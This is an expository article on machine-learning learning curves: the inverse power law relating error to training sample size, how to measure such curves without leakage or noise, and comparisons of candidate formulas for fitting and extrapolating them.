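# Learning Curves and Inverse Power Laws: How Model Accuracy Depends on Training Sample Size

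## What a learning curve is and what an inverse power law says

A learning curve plots a trained model's performance on new cases against the number of examples it learned from. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Model builders use learning curves to compare methods and to judge whether more data would be worth its price. On most tasks, the error falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and a short formula called the inverse power law often describes this fall well.

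### Error on new cases

An example here is an input paired with its correct output. In *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012) used sentences from hospital discharge summaries, each labelled by a person according to whether the patient smoked. A learning algorithm takes a collection of examples, the training set, and returns a model, which is a rule that produces an output for any input. The sample size, n, is the number of examples in the training set. For a language model, which learns to predict how a text continues, n is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text.

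Performance on the training set does not reliably predict performance on other data. In their tutorial for malaria researchers, *How to use learning curves to evaluate the sample size*, Zaloumis, Rajasekhar and Simpson (2025) describe an extreme case in which a model fitted to one person reproduces that person's measurement perfectly but predicts those of twenty other people badly. Researchers therefore keep back a test set of pairs that the algorithm never trains on. The error rate is the share of test cases the model gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right, so the two add up to 1.

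Many models give a probability for each possible answer, which allows a finer measure than the error rate. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The error rate counts all correct answers equally, whereas cross-entropy is lower when the model gave the correct answer a higher probability. Cross-entropy is the usual measure for language models, since a text can often continue in several reasonable ways.

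Two training sets of 100 examples from the same source will produce two different models, one of them luckier than the other. The definition of a learning curve removes the luck by averaging. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, write it as

error(n) = E[ R( A(S_n) ) ]

apart from a change of symbol on the left. It reads from the inside out. Draw a training set S_n of n independent pairs from the source, run the algorithm A on it, and take R, the resulting model's expected error over all new cases from that source. Then average (E) over every training set that the draw could have produced. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, average over the algorithm's own randomness as well.

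A learning curve in this sense is specific to one algorithm and one data source. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody has all the data from the source, so people plot estimates at a few sample sizes. Zaloumis and colleagues simulated gene-activity data for 1,043 malaria parasite samples and trained two algorithms to predict which infections would clear slowly after treatment. With 20 training samples, both algorithms had a balanced error rate (the mean of the error rates in the two classes) of 50%, no better than guessing. With 835 samples, the rate fell to 14% for one and 22% for the other.

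### The other plot with the same name

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus drew the first learning curves in 1885. In *Memory*, he reports that he could recite 7 nonsense syllables after one reading, but needed 16.6 repetitions for 12 syllables and 44 for 24. Viering and Loog trace the English term to 1903 and its first use for learning machines to a 1957 discussion in the journal *Philosophy*. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt used the term in his analysis of the perceptron, an early neural network, but he applied it to a plot of performance over the course of training.

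That second usage is still common and causes confusion. A training curve shows performance against the number of training steps or epochs (complete passes over the data). As Mohr and van Rijn explain, it shows how much the algorithm can learn from a fixed set of examples, whereas a learning curve shows how performance changes as that set grows. Each point on a learning curve is, in effect, the end of one training curve.

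*Deep generative model of RNAs based on variational autoencoder with context-free grammar* has a section headed "Learning curves", which plots loss at each epoch for a fixed split of the sequences into 70% for training and 30% for testing. The loss stopped falling at around 100 epochs for every RNA family. This is a reason not to train for longer, but it doesn't show whether more sequences would help. A reader who takes "learning curve" to mean a plot of performance against training sample size could easily conclude that they would not.

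The two plots are even easier to confuse for language models, because training often uses each token only once, so steps and tokens increase together. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, distinguishes another relation that is also called a learning curve, the scaling law, which gives error as a function of model size, data and computation together. A learning curve in the sense used here shows how that error changes with the amount of data when model size and computation are held fixed. Training is data-limited when the amount of data limits performance, rather than model size or computation. In other conditions, the curve will flatten for reasons that have little to do with data.

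### The formula and its three parameters

Attempts to fit formulas to learning are older than computers. Kadie (1995), in *Seer*, begins the history in 1919, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone compared 40 curve shapes on data from people learning to type and preferred a hyperbola. For machine learning, Mohr and van Rijn credit the three-parameter inverse power law to two groups who apparently arrived at it independently in the 1990s. One of them had a practical worry. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, a 1993 paper from AT&T Bell Laboratories, wanted to know whether a new network for reading handwritten digits deserved three weeks of training on 60,000 examples, and they wanted to know it from smaller runs. The formula is

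error(n) = a + b·n^(-c)

where a is zero or more, and b and c are positive.

The asymptote, a, is the error that the fitted curve approaches as n grows without limit. Part of it comes from the task. If two patients have identical records but different diagnoses, no rule that uses only the records can get both right. The lowest error that any rule could reach is called the Bayes error. Another part comes from the method, and a better-suited model can reduce it. For example, a straight line cannot match a curved relationship, however many data points it is fitted to. Novikov calls this part the approximation error and notes that it does not depend on sample size.

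For a classifier working from protein measurements, *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers* reports the fitted error curve 0.02 + 1.052·n^(-0.597), which gives 10% error at 75 training samples. The paper treats the 0.02 as the Bayes error. That would be correct only if the classifier could represent the best possible rule and the fit had located the asymptote correctly.

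Under cross-entropy loss, a perfect model still has a positive loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the exact identity that the loss equals the uncertainty that remains in the answer once the input is known (its conditional entropy) plus the average divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. More data can reduce only the divergence. A model of a fair coin cannot average a loss below 0.693 per toss, however many tosses it has seen. For a language model of fixed size, the asymptote also includes the loss from whatever a model of that size cannot capture, so Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fit separate values of all three parameters for each size.

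The excess error, b·n^(-c), is the error above the asymptote, and more data can remove it. The scale, b, sets its size at a given n, and the exponent, c, sets how fast it shrinks as n grows.

Symbols and terms vary between papers, so readers have to check how each one defines them. Figueroa and colleagues model accuracy as (1 − a) − b·n^c, with c negative, and call b the "learning rate". The protein paper uses that term for the exponent, and people who train neural networks use it for the size of an optimisation step. In Viering and Loog's formula table, c is the asymptote rather than the exponent.

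### A worked example

Take an invented classifier with a = 0.08, b = 1.2 and c = 0.4:

error(n) = 0.08 + 1.2·n^(-0.4)

| Training examples | Excess error (percentage points) | Total error | Fall in error if n doubles (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.0 | 27.0% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 15.6% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 11.0% | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 9.2% | 0.3 |

The gains in the last column shrink, but each is the same fraction of the excess error next to it. Doubling n changes the excess error from b·n^(-c) to b·(2n)^(-c), which multiplies it by 2^(-c). This factor doesn't depend on n or b. With c = 0.4 it is 0.76, so each doubling removes about 24% of the excess error, whether it adds 100 examples or 100,000.

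The 24% applies only to the excess error. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 20,000 examples lowers the total error from 11.0% to 10.3%, a relative improvement of under 7%, because the asymptote makes up most of the error at that size.

Logarithms make the regularity visible. Subtracting a from both sides of the formula and taking logs gives

log(error(n) − a) = log b − c·log n

which is the equation of a straight line in log n, with slope −c. In the example, each tenfold increase in data lowers the base-10 logarithm of the excess by 0.4, from −0.72 at 100 examples to −1.12, −1.52 and −1.92. The implication also runs the other way. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that if the slope on log-log axes is constant over some range, then the excess error over that range must be a power law.

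The total error forms a straight line on those axes only if a is zero. In the example, its slope is about −0.28 near 100 examples and only −0.05 near 100,000. Ignoring the asymptote and fitting a straight line to the four totals would give an exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.4. Barkeshli and colleagues warn of this mistake in work on language models, where they find that leaving out the asymptote can understate exponents by more than a factor of two.

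### How much data halves the excess

Multiplying the sample size n by k multiplies the excess error by k^(-c), so halving the excess error requires k = 2^(1/c), whatever the current n.

| Exponent c | Excess removed by each doubling | Data needed to halve the excess | Data needed to cut the excess to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.35 | 22% | about 7 times | about 720 times |
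| 0.2 | 13% | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | 7% | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

Modest-looking differences in c are thus enormous differences in cost, and exponents near the bottom of the table do occur in practice.

The scale b matters too, but less. Solving the formula for n shows that an excess error of e requires (b/e)^(1/c) examples. In the worked example, a change of method that halved b would be equivalent to having 5.7 times as much data at every sample size. A change that raised c from 0.4 to 0.5 without changing b would be equivalent to having about 3 times as much data at 100 examples and 10 times as much at 10,000, and this multiple would keep growing with sample size. Comparing methods at one small sample size cannot show which of these two kinds of improvement has occurred.

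### Where the formula stops

Under the formula, the expected error keeps falling however large the training sample gets, but each extra example helps less. One extra example at n = 10,000 lowers the expected error about 1/630 as much as one at n = 100. If the decline were exponential instead, with every additional 1,000 examples halving the excess error, 10,000 additional examples would cut the excess to about a thousandth, and for most purposes there would be little left to learn.

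Where a power-law curve ends depends on the tolerance chosen. Mohr and van Rijn define the saturation point as the sample size beyond which performance stays within a small chosen distance of its limit. For the example curve, that size is about 158,000 examples with a tolerance of 1 percentage point and about 50 million with a tolerance of 0.1 points. Viering and Loog point out that a plot with n on a linear axis can hide small but real gains. Deciding whether a measured curve has levelled off therefore requires statistical tests.

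With b and c positive, the formula also describes only well-behaved curves, on which the error never rises with more data and the gains shrink steadily. A curve that rises or jumps needs another description.

At small n, the power law can predict impossible error rates. The example formula gives an error of 128% for a single training example, and the protein fit gives 107%. On a task with two equally common classes, where random guessing is wrong half the time, the example formula predicts a higher error than guessing until n reaches about 14. Zhao and Ren describe the power law as the middle part of the learning curve, between an early plateau, where the model can only make its best guess, and a late plateau at the asymptote. A fitted exponent describes the range of sample sizes on which it was measured. Extrapolation, which uses a fitted curve to predict performance at untested sizes, assumes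 that the same power law holds beyond that range.

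## How to measure a learning curve

With only one pool of labelled cases, a researcher can approximate the average that defines a learning curve by training on many random subsets of the pool and testing on cases outside each subset. A careless setup makes the curve noisy, and some common shortcuts also distort its shape, making additional data look more or less useful than it is.

### The procedure

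Suppose the pool holds 25,000 labelled cases.

1. Set aside a random test set, here 5,000 cases, and do not touch it until the scoring.
2. Choose training sizes on a geometric grid, where each size is a fixed multiple of the one before: 313, 625, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000.
3. At each size, draw several random subsets of the remaining cases, without replacement.
4. Run the whole training routine from scratch on each subset, including the preprocessing and the choice of settings, with a new random seed each time.
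5. Score every model on the test set, and save the result for each test case as well as the total.
6. Average the errors at each size, and report the spread and the number of subsets along with the average.

The grid is geometric because excess error under a power law is a straight line on log-log axes, and equal ratios space the points evenly along it. If sizes double and training time is proportional to n, one run at each of the smaller sizes takes about as long in total as one run at the largest. But doubling can miss a bump between two sizes. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) used sizes only 9% apart for their database of curves, *LCDB 1.1*, and found irregularities that a grid four times coarser had hidden.

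The number of subsets depends mostly on how much computation each run takes. *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* (2023) uses 50 sizes with 100 draws at each, or 5,000 draws for one curve. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) uses 30 subsets at most sizes but only one each at 2 million and 3 million records. The largest sizes often get the fewest repeats, which is awkward because they matter most for extrapolation.

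The standard deviation across subsets shows how far the result of a single training run may differ from the average. If the runs are independent, which they rarely are, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of subsets gives the standard error of the average.

### Which cases train and which test

A fixed test set works well when the pool of cases is large. In a pool of only 300 patients, holding cases back for testing noticeably shrinks the training set, so cross-validation uses each case for both purposes in different rounds. The analyst splits the pool into k parts (folds), trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has served as the test set. For a learning curve, the analyst also trims each training portion to the desired size. Viering and Loog object that this wastes the trimmed cases, which could have been used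 for testing, and that the folds limit the curve's range, which ends at 80% of the pool with five folds. They suggest drawing a training set of the desired size directly and testing on all the other cases. The test sets of different draws then overlap, so the scores are not independent.

Kadie devised a variant called generalized cross-validation for pools of a few hundred cases. It runs a separate cross-validation at each training sample size, so every case is tested exactly once per size. Kadie concedes that reusing the same cases across sizes rules out good confidence intervals for predictions.

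In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) prefer the bootstrap for benchmarks that compare algorithms. The bootstrap draws as many training cases as the pool contains, with replacement, and tests on the cases it never drew. It is a poor choice for a learning curve because the score doesn't correspond to a definite training sample size n. The training sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases in the pool, and Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012) argue in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* that a duplicate adds less information than a new case.

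The analyst can nest the subsets, so that the 1,250 cases include the earlier 625, or draw a new subset at each size. Nesting imitates a project that collects data over time. It suits a team that already has 625 cases and wants to know how much adding cases would help, whereas a team with no data needs the average over many possible starting samples. Nested curves also look smoother because neighbouring points share many of the same cases, so a whole curve can be too high or too low without looking wrong. The remedy is to reshuffle the pool and repeat the entire sequence.

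Random subsets are nearly independent only when they are small compared with the pool. Two subsets that each contain 90% of the pool share 90% of their members on average, and at 100% there is only one possible subset. The spread in results therefore shrinks as the subsets approach the size of the pool, even if the models are no more stable there. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, avoid the overlap by training on separate partitions, for example four networks on four quarters of the data. This allows only two networks at half the data and one at the full data.

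### Retuning at every size

Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the strength of the penalty on complicated rules or the number of layers in a network. Viering and Loog warn against tuning them once and reusing them along the whole curve, because the best values can depend strongly on n. If λ stands for the settings, a perfectly tuned learner has the curve

error(n) = min over λ of error_λ(n)

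Using the best λ at each sample size gives the lower edge of the family of curves for fixed λ. A curve for a fixed λ touches that edge at sample sizes where that λ is best and lies above it elsewhere.

In an invented example, a small network has error 0.12 + 0.8·n^(-0.4) and a large one has error 0.06 + 2.3·n^(-0.4), where n is the number of training examples. The small network is better with 300 examples (20% error against 29%), but the large one is better with 30,000 (9.7% against 13.3%). An analyst who picks the small network at n = 300 and keeps it will understate the value of more data, because the error settles towards 12%, and may stop collecting data. Another who picks the large network at n = 30,000 and reruns it on small subsets will overstate the value of data, because the error falls from 29% to 9.7%, whereas a fair curve, which uses the better network at each sample size, starts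 at 20%.

The ranking of real networks does not always change with n like this. Hoiem and colleagues were surprised to find that larger image classifiers tended to do better, especially on small training sets. This may be partly because most of their networks started from weights already trained on a large image collection. Finding the best model size requires trying several at each n.

Fully retuning on every subset takes a lot of compute, so most people compromise. *Births are difficult to predict* reports tuning a survey-based model once per size and reusing the settings for all 30 subsets, but leaving a register-based model on default settings throughout. Hoiem and colleagues reset the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the optimisation steps) at each n and fixed nearly everything else. They also cite a suggestion by Hestness and colleagues (2017) that a poor power-law fit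 can be a sign of poor tuning. The curve may also have a genuine bend, and retuning is how to tell the two apart.

The cases used to choose a model's settings must not come from the test set. They count towards n because they also cost money to label. Bouthillier and colleagues define n as training and validation cases together, so a model with 800 training cases and 200 more for tuning has an n of 1,000.

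### Leakage from preprocessing

Most pipelines process the inputs before training, for example by filling in missing values with an average, rescaling each measurement, or discarding measurements that look uninformative. Each of these steps estimates something from data. If the analyst runs them once on the whole pool of 25,000 cases, a model nominally trained on 100 cases also uses information from the others, including the test cases, which is called leakage.

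Yan and colleagues distinguish two uses of a learning curve. One is to choose quickly among algorithms. The user already has the full dataset in this case, so preprocessing fitted on all of it is acceptable. The other is to find out how much data to collect. Someone with only 100 cases would not have the other 24,900, so preprocessing fitted on all of them leaks information and makes the answer wrong. An earlier version of their database had filled in missing values using the whole dataset, so they built the new one both with and without this leakage.

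Fitting a preprocessing step on the full dataset usually lowers the measured error most at small n, because a training subset of, say, 100 cases gives poor estimates on its own. This makes the left end of the error curve too low and the curve too flat, so more data appears to be worth less than it is. Using the full dataset to select measurements by their relation to the correct answers is especially dangerous, because it passes information about the test labels to the model. Refitting every step on each training subset and applying it unchanged to the test cases prevents these problems.

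### Luck in the training set and luck in the test set

A measured error differs from the true curve partly because the training subset was lucky or unlucky, and partly because the test cases were easier or harder than usual. Kadie's 1995 thesis models these separately. For a rule with true accuracy p, the number of correct answers on k independent test cases follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. But p itself varies with the training set. A decision-tree program might add a branch with 50 examples that it didn't add with 49, and end up less accurate. Kadie therefore draws p from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined between 0 and 1, whose width depends on a parameter called pvar. Under this model, the variance of the measured accuracy is

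p(1 − p)·[r + (1 − r)/k], where r = pvar/(1 + pvar)

and p now stands for the average accuracy. The part with k shrinks as the test set grows. The part with r alone does not, and only averaging over more training sets reduces it.

Kadie estimated pvar at 0.013 on 307 soybean-disease cases. At 84% accuracy, this means that the accuracy of rules trained on different subsets has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Testing on a fold of 30 cases introduces a separate standard deviation of about 7 points. When Kadie used only 100 cases to predict performance on nearly the full set, the estimates of pvar were too uncertain to be useful, and the plain binomial model did about as well.

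For neural networks with more data, the test set seems to account for even more of the noise. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds each, on five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and the random starting weights generally caused less than half as much. On the three classification tasks they checked, the binomial formula for the test set roughly reproduced the spread from resampling. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that seeds that did well on one test set did no better than average on a second. Hoiem and colleagues model the variance between trained networks as a constant, for starting weights and optimisation, plus a term proportional to 1/n, for the choice of training examples. The second term is larger when n is small, which fits Kadie's finding of a visible training-set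 effect in pools of a few hundred cases.

Test noise can be calculated in advance. The standard error of an error rate e on m test cases is √(e(1 − e)/m). The example curve from the previous section has 11% error at n = 10,000. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is √(0.11 × 0.89/1,000), or about 1 percentage point. The curve predicts a gain of 0.7 points from doubling the data to 20,000. If each model had its own 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points, twice the gain. Each model would need about 15,000 test cases before a 0.7-point gain reached 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance.

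In small studies, this noise can hide the curve's true shape. Beleites and colleagues simulated light spectra from blood cells, with 25 cases per class. Cross-validation showed two dips in the curve for white blood cells at points where the models had done exceptionally well. With real spectra, about 20 training cases per class were enough to recognise 90% of white blood cells, but confirming that figure to within about 5 percentage points either way takes 141 test cases. Repeating the cross-validation does not reveal the problem, because if the models are stable, every repeat gives the same answers and the spread is zero, however few the test cases.

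### Comparing on the same test cases

Much of the test noise cancels when both models face the same cases, because a hard case tends to be hard for both. For two scores A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is large when the models fail on the same cases. Suppose that, in the example, the model trained on 10,000 cases alone fails on 2.4% of the test set and the model trained on 20,000 alone fails on 1.7%. The difference is still 0.7 points, but its standard error with 1,000 cases falls from 1.4 to 0.64. About 3,200 test cases would now reach the threshold instead of 15,000 for each model. This is why the procedure saves the result for each case.

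*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons for language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates their benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models that solve half the problems, pairing reduces the standard error of a difference in accuracy from 6 percentage points to 4, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to 1 or 2.

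Pairing two models compares only those two models. A claim about sample sizes requires training on several subsets of each size and averaging the differences. Reusing one test set also hides any error that all the points share, an objection Wang makes to training curves that applies equally here. If the test cases are easy, the measured error will be too low at every sample size, even though the curve looks smooth. The slope may still be about right, but the asymptote will be too low.

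### When the sample is not random

Resampling cannot show that the pool is unrepresentative, because every subset comes from that pool. Kadie ran 30 trials on a set of 226 cases of hearing disorders. Each trial started from 100 cases chosen at random and predicted the accuracy with 218 training cases. The measured accuracy was 78.8%. The best trial predicted it exactly, the median trial predicted 71.7% and the worst predicted 60.6%, although even the worst curve closely fitted its own 100 cases.

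Cases often come in groups, such as several scans per patient, and the number of independent groups then matters more than the number of cases. Beleites and colleagues had about 2,500 spectra, but from only five donors and five batches of cultured cells. Their classifier recognised 91% of the spectra from one breast-cancer cell line when they split the spectra at random, but only 31% when they kept each batch entirely in either the training set or the test set. For grouped data, the sample size on a learning curve should be the number of patients or batches, and none of these should be divided between the training and test sets.

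Hand-picked examples also produce a different curve. Kadie recounts a 1989 experiment by B. R. Gaines on prescribing contact lenses, in which a rule-learning program needed 18 critical cases chosen by an expert but 90 representative ones. With errors in a quarter of the cases, it needed 326. A curve measured on carefully chosen early cases is therefore a poor guide to how much routine ones will improve accuracy. If the data are sorted by date or site, taking the first n rows changes the kind of cases in the sample as well as their number, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of sample size.

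Keeping the pool's class proportions in every subset reduces the noise, as Viering and Loog note, but altering those proportions changes the curve. In Kadie's simplest case, a learner sees one example and always guesses its class. It is right 50% of the time with two equal classes and 82% of the time with a 90/10 split.

The test set should come from the population the model will be used on, and the training subsets should come from the source that will supply any further data. If the source and population differ, the curve shows how additional data from that source would affect error on that population, and it may level off at a higher error than if they matched. For example, adding more images from one hospital doesn't give the model any examples from another hospital's scanner.

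## How to choose a formula and fit it

The analyst measures the average error at perhaps six or eight sample sizes. To predict the error at an untested size, the analyst has to fit a curve to those points, and the inverse power law is one of several formulas they could use. The formulas tend to give similar predictions between the measured sizes but very different ones beyond them.

### The candidates

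The table lists the main candidate formulas, all written for error. As before, a is the asymptote, b is the scale and c is the exponent. The other letters are additional positive constants to fit.

| Name | error(n) | Limit as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Power law without asymptote | b·n^(-c) | 0 |
| Power law with asymptote | a + b·n^(-c) | a |
| Shifted power law | a + b·(n + d)^(-c) | a |
| Logarithm | p − q·log n | none: falls below zero |
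| Exponential | a + b·e^(-kn) | a |
| Morgan-Mercer-Flodin (MMF) | a + (s − a)·k/(k + n^c) | a |
| Weibull | a + b·e^(-k·n^c) | a |

Mohr and van Rijn say the power law with an asymptote is by far the most widely used formula. The shifted version adds a constant d to the sample size, which bends the curve at small n and makes almost no difference once n is much larger than d. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) includes the shifted version among three candidates for language tasks and writes it as accuracy = a − (b·N + c)^(-d). This is the same curve with the constants rearranged, so that d is the exponent and the shift is c/b.

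The MMF formula gives an error of s when n is zero. Once n^c is much larger than k, its excess error is close to (s − a)·k·n^(-c), which is a power law. The formula can therefore describe both an early plateau, where the model performs at about chance level, and a later power-law decline. The Weibull formula becomes the plain exponential when c is 1. When c is below 1 it falls more gently, but each doubling of the data still removes a growing share of the excess error, whereas a power law removes a constant share.

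The invented classifier from the first section, whose error is 0.08 + 1.2·n^(-0.4), shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose an analyst has measured its error exactly between 100 and 1,000 examples and draws each rival formula through the true values at both ends. The exponential has a third parameter, so the analyst also draws it through the true value at 550.

| Formula | Error at 300 | Error at 10,000 | Error at 100,000 |
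|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | 20.3% | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| Power law without asymptote | 20.8% | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| Logarithm | 21.6% | 4.1% | −7.3% |
| Exponential with asymptote | 21.1% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

At 300 examples, the predictions of all four formulas are within 1.3 percentage points of each other, and ordinary test noise could hide a gap that small. At 100,000 examples, the exponential implies that more data stopped being useful at a much smaller sample size, while the logarithm predicts an impossible value.

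The logarithm must eventually fail on any score with a limit. It predicts that the error falls by the same amount, q·log 2, each time the sample size doubles, so the predicted error reaches zero at a finite sample size (about 23,000 in the example) and then becomes negative. Error rates and cross-entropy losses cannot be negative, and accuracy cannot exceed 1. For this reason, Viering and Loog doubt a 2017 claim by Google researchers that the precision of their image recognition rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. A logarithm can still describe a short stretch of a curve well, so it sometimes fits best in comparisons that don't test larger sample sizes.

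### The contests

Researchers have compared these formulas on real curves since the 1990s, and which one did best has depended heavily on which formulas they included and how they scored them.

In *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, Frey and Fisher (1999) tested C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 public datasets. The power law fitted better than a straight line, a logarithm and an exponential on 12 of them. Neither the power law nor the exponential had an asymptote, which probably hurt the exponential more because it soon drops to almost zero without one. Gu, Hu and Liu (2001) extended the comparison to eight larger datasets and added a second learning method, logistic regression. They compared six formulas, including MMF and Weibull, and according to Viering and Loog the power law with an asymptote extrapolated best overall. In a 2005 study by Singh, the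 logarithm did best on three of four datasets, but the study left out the power law with an asymptote.

Brumen, Rozman and colleagues (2014) provided the strongest early evidence against the power law in *Best-Fit Learning Curve Model for the C4.5 Algorithm*. They measured C4.5 on 121 datasets, starting at 50 cases and adding 10 at a time. They then fitted a straight line, a logarithm, and a power law and an exponential, both with asymptotes. All four formulas fitted significantly better than chance on 86 datasets. The exponential had the lowest mean squared error on 64 of these, the power law on 13, the straight line on 6 and the logarithm on 3.

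The exponential clearly described those curves better, but Brumen and colleagues scored each formula on the same points they had fitted it to, which is little evidence of how well it predicts new ones. The equal steps of 10 may also have helped the exponential, because on a dataset of 2,000 cases they put about three-quarters of the points above n = 500, where many curves are nearly flat. The better formula also varied by dataset. On a letter-recognition dataset with about 2,000 measured sizes, the power law explained 98% of the variance in error and the exponential 90%, while on an even longer curve for chess endgames, the exponential explained 96% and the power law 91%.

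Members of the same group later reversed the result in *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling* (Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak, 2021), which used 130 datasets and four learning methods: decision trees, neural networks, naive Bayes and support vector machines. Over 352 complete curves, the power law fitted significantly better than the exponential, and the logarithm fitted worst. The power law also predicted best when they fitted the formulas to the first half or first three-quarters of a curve. When they used only the first quarter, its squared error was lower than the exponential's, but not significantly. They scored predictions on the whole curve, including the points used for fitting, so the score did not measure extrapolation alone. They had also changed the step size, the way they split the data and the range of learning methods since the earlier study, so it is hard to say what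 reversed the ranking.

The broadest comparison so far tested formulas only on sample sizes they had not been fitted to. Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) built the database *LCDB 1.0*, first presented in 2022, by running 20 learning methods on 246 datasets and averaging each curve over 25 splits. They fitted 16 candidate formulas to the early part of each curve and compared the predictions at the largest size. One candidate was a baseline that repeats the last observed error, as if more data would bring no improvement. The table gives average ranks for some of the candidates, from 1 (always best) to 16 (always worst).

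| Candidate | All fits | Fitted to sizes up to 5% of the data | Up to 20% | Up to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law | 5.95 | 6.48 | 5.98 | 5.65 |
| MMF | 6.08 | 6.91 | 6.10 | 5.59 |
| Last observed error | 6.34 | 7.27 | 6.77 | 5.16 |
| Weibull | 6.58 | 7.28 | 6.58 | 6.12 |
| Power law with asymptote | 7.26 | 7.41 | 7.00 | 7.34 |
| Exponential with asymptote | 8.75 | 8.23 | 8.98 | 9.48 |
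| Logarithm | 9.58 | 8.72 | 9.48 | 10.24 |
| Power law without asymptote | 10.32 | 9.28 | 10.46 | 11.02 |

MMF came first and Weibull second in pairwise tests, although the shifted power law had the best (lowest) average rank. The two methods can disagree because a formula's average rank depends on which other formulas are included, while a pairwise test compares only two. Mohr and colleagues also had trouble with some of the fits and advise readers to treat the ranking with caution.

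The ordinary three-parameter power law did worse on average than assuming that the error would stay at its last observed value. This is partly because many curves in the database are flat by the end, which makes that assumption hard to beat. Ranks also ignore the size of a mistake, and someone deciding whether to pay for ten times as much data cares most about the curves that are still falling. When Yan and colleagues refitted the shifted power law, MMF and Weibull to their newer database, they first removed the flat curves because these are too easy to fit. Curves that rise or jump are also a problem for all of these formulas, and *Learning Curves Database 1.1*, the data release for that work, reports that about 15% of curves are significantly ill-behaved.

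The most recent challenge to fixed formulas is a method from *Learning Curves with Little Data* (Turan, 2026), which looks up the 100 stored curves most similar to the start of a new one and uses their typical shapes to extend it. The database holds 11,240 curves, mostly from artificial problems and including some chosen because their error rises with more data. Each curve ran from 2 to 100 training examples, and the task was to predict the error at 100. On classification problems, given the first 50 points, the method had an average rank of 1.8 among six competitors, against 2.7 for Weibull and 3.0 for MMF. When Turan deliberately gave it the least similar stored curves, its average rank worsened to 5.8. The stored curves came from the same families of problems as the test curves, so the result applies to people who already have a library of curves from closely related tasks.

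For a single new project, a sensible approach is to fit the three-parameter power law, at least one four-parameter formula and the no-improvement baseline. If their predictions differ by 3 percentage points at the target sample size, the forecast is uncertain by at least that much, even if the interval around each prediction is narrower.

### From points to parameters

The quickest way to fit a power law is to take logarithms of the errors and the sample sizes and fit a straight line, as some early studies apparently did. This assumes an asymptote of zero and, as the first section showed, can make the exponent far too small. Subtracting a guessed asymptote first does not help much. If the asymptote is 8% and an error of 8.5% is measured with a standard error of 1 point, the measurement could easily fall below 8%, and the difference would then be negative and have no logarithm.

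Nonlinear least squares avoids this by working with the errors themselves. It looks for the a, b and c that minimise

Σ w_i·(e_i − a − b·n_i^(-c))²

where e_i is the error measured at size n_i and w_i is the weight given to that measurement. For the three-parameter power law, there is a simple way to do it, which Hoiem and colleagues use. Once c is fixed, the formula is a straight line in the quantity n^(-c), so ordinary linear regression gives the best a and b exactly.

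1. Set c to 0.01 and compute x_i = n_i^(-c) for every measured size.
2. Fit the line e = a + b·x by weighted linear regression. The intercept is a and the slope is b.
3. Record the weighted sum of squared misses.
4. Repeat for c = 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, and keep the c with the smallest sum.

Hoiem and colleagues add a small penalty for values of c far from 0.5, the value standard theory suggests, to make the fit more stable when there are few points.

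Four-parameter formulas usually need a general optimiser, such as the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. It can stop at a poor solution or diverge towards infinity, so the analyst should start it from several different guesses and keep the best result. Mohr and colleagues used five random starts per curve. Turan used 100 for MMF and Weibull and still had to drop 9% of the test results because at least one formula had diverged.

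### Using the training error as well

The asymptote is the hardest parameter to locate because it lies beyond all the data. Cortes and colleagues found a way to get more information about it from the same training runs. In 1993 they proposed measuring each model's error on its own training examples as well as on the test set. Training error is usually lower than test error, and it tends to rise with n, since a larger set is harder to fit completely. They assumed that the two errors approach the same asymptote from opposite sides, at the same rate:

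test error = a + b·n^(-c)
training error = a − b·n^(-c)

Adding the two gives the constant 2a. Subtracting them cancels the asymptote and leaves 2b·n^(-c). On log-log axes, the sum is therefore a horizontal line and the difference is a straight line with slope −c.

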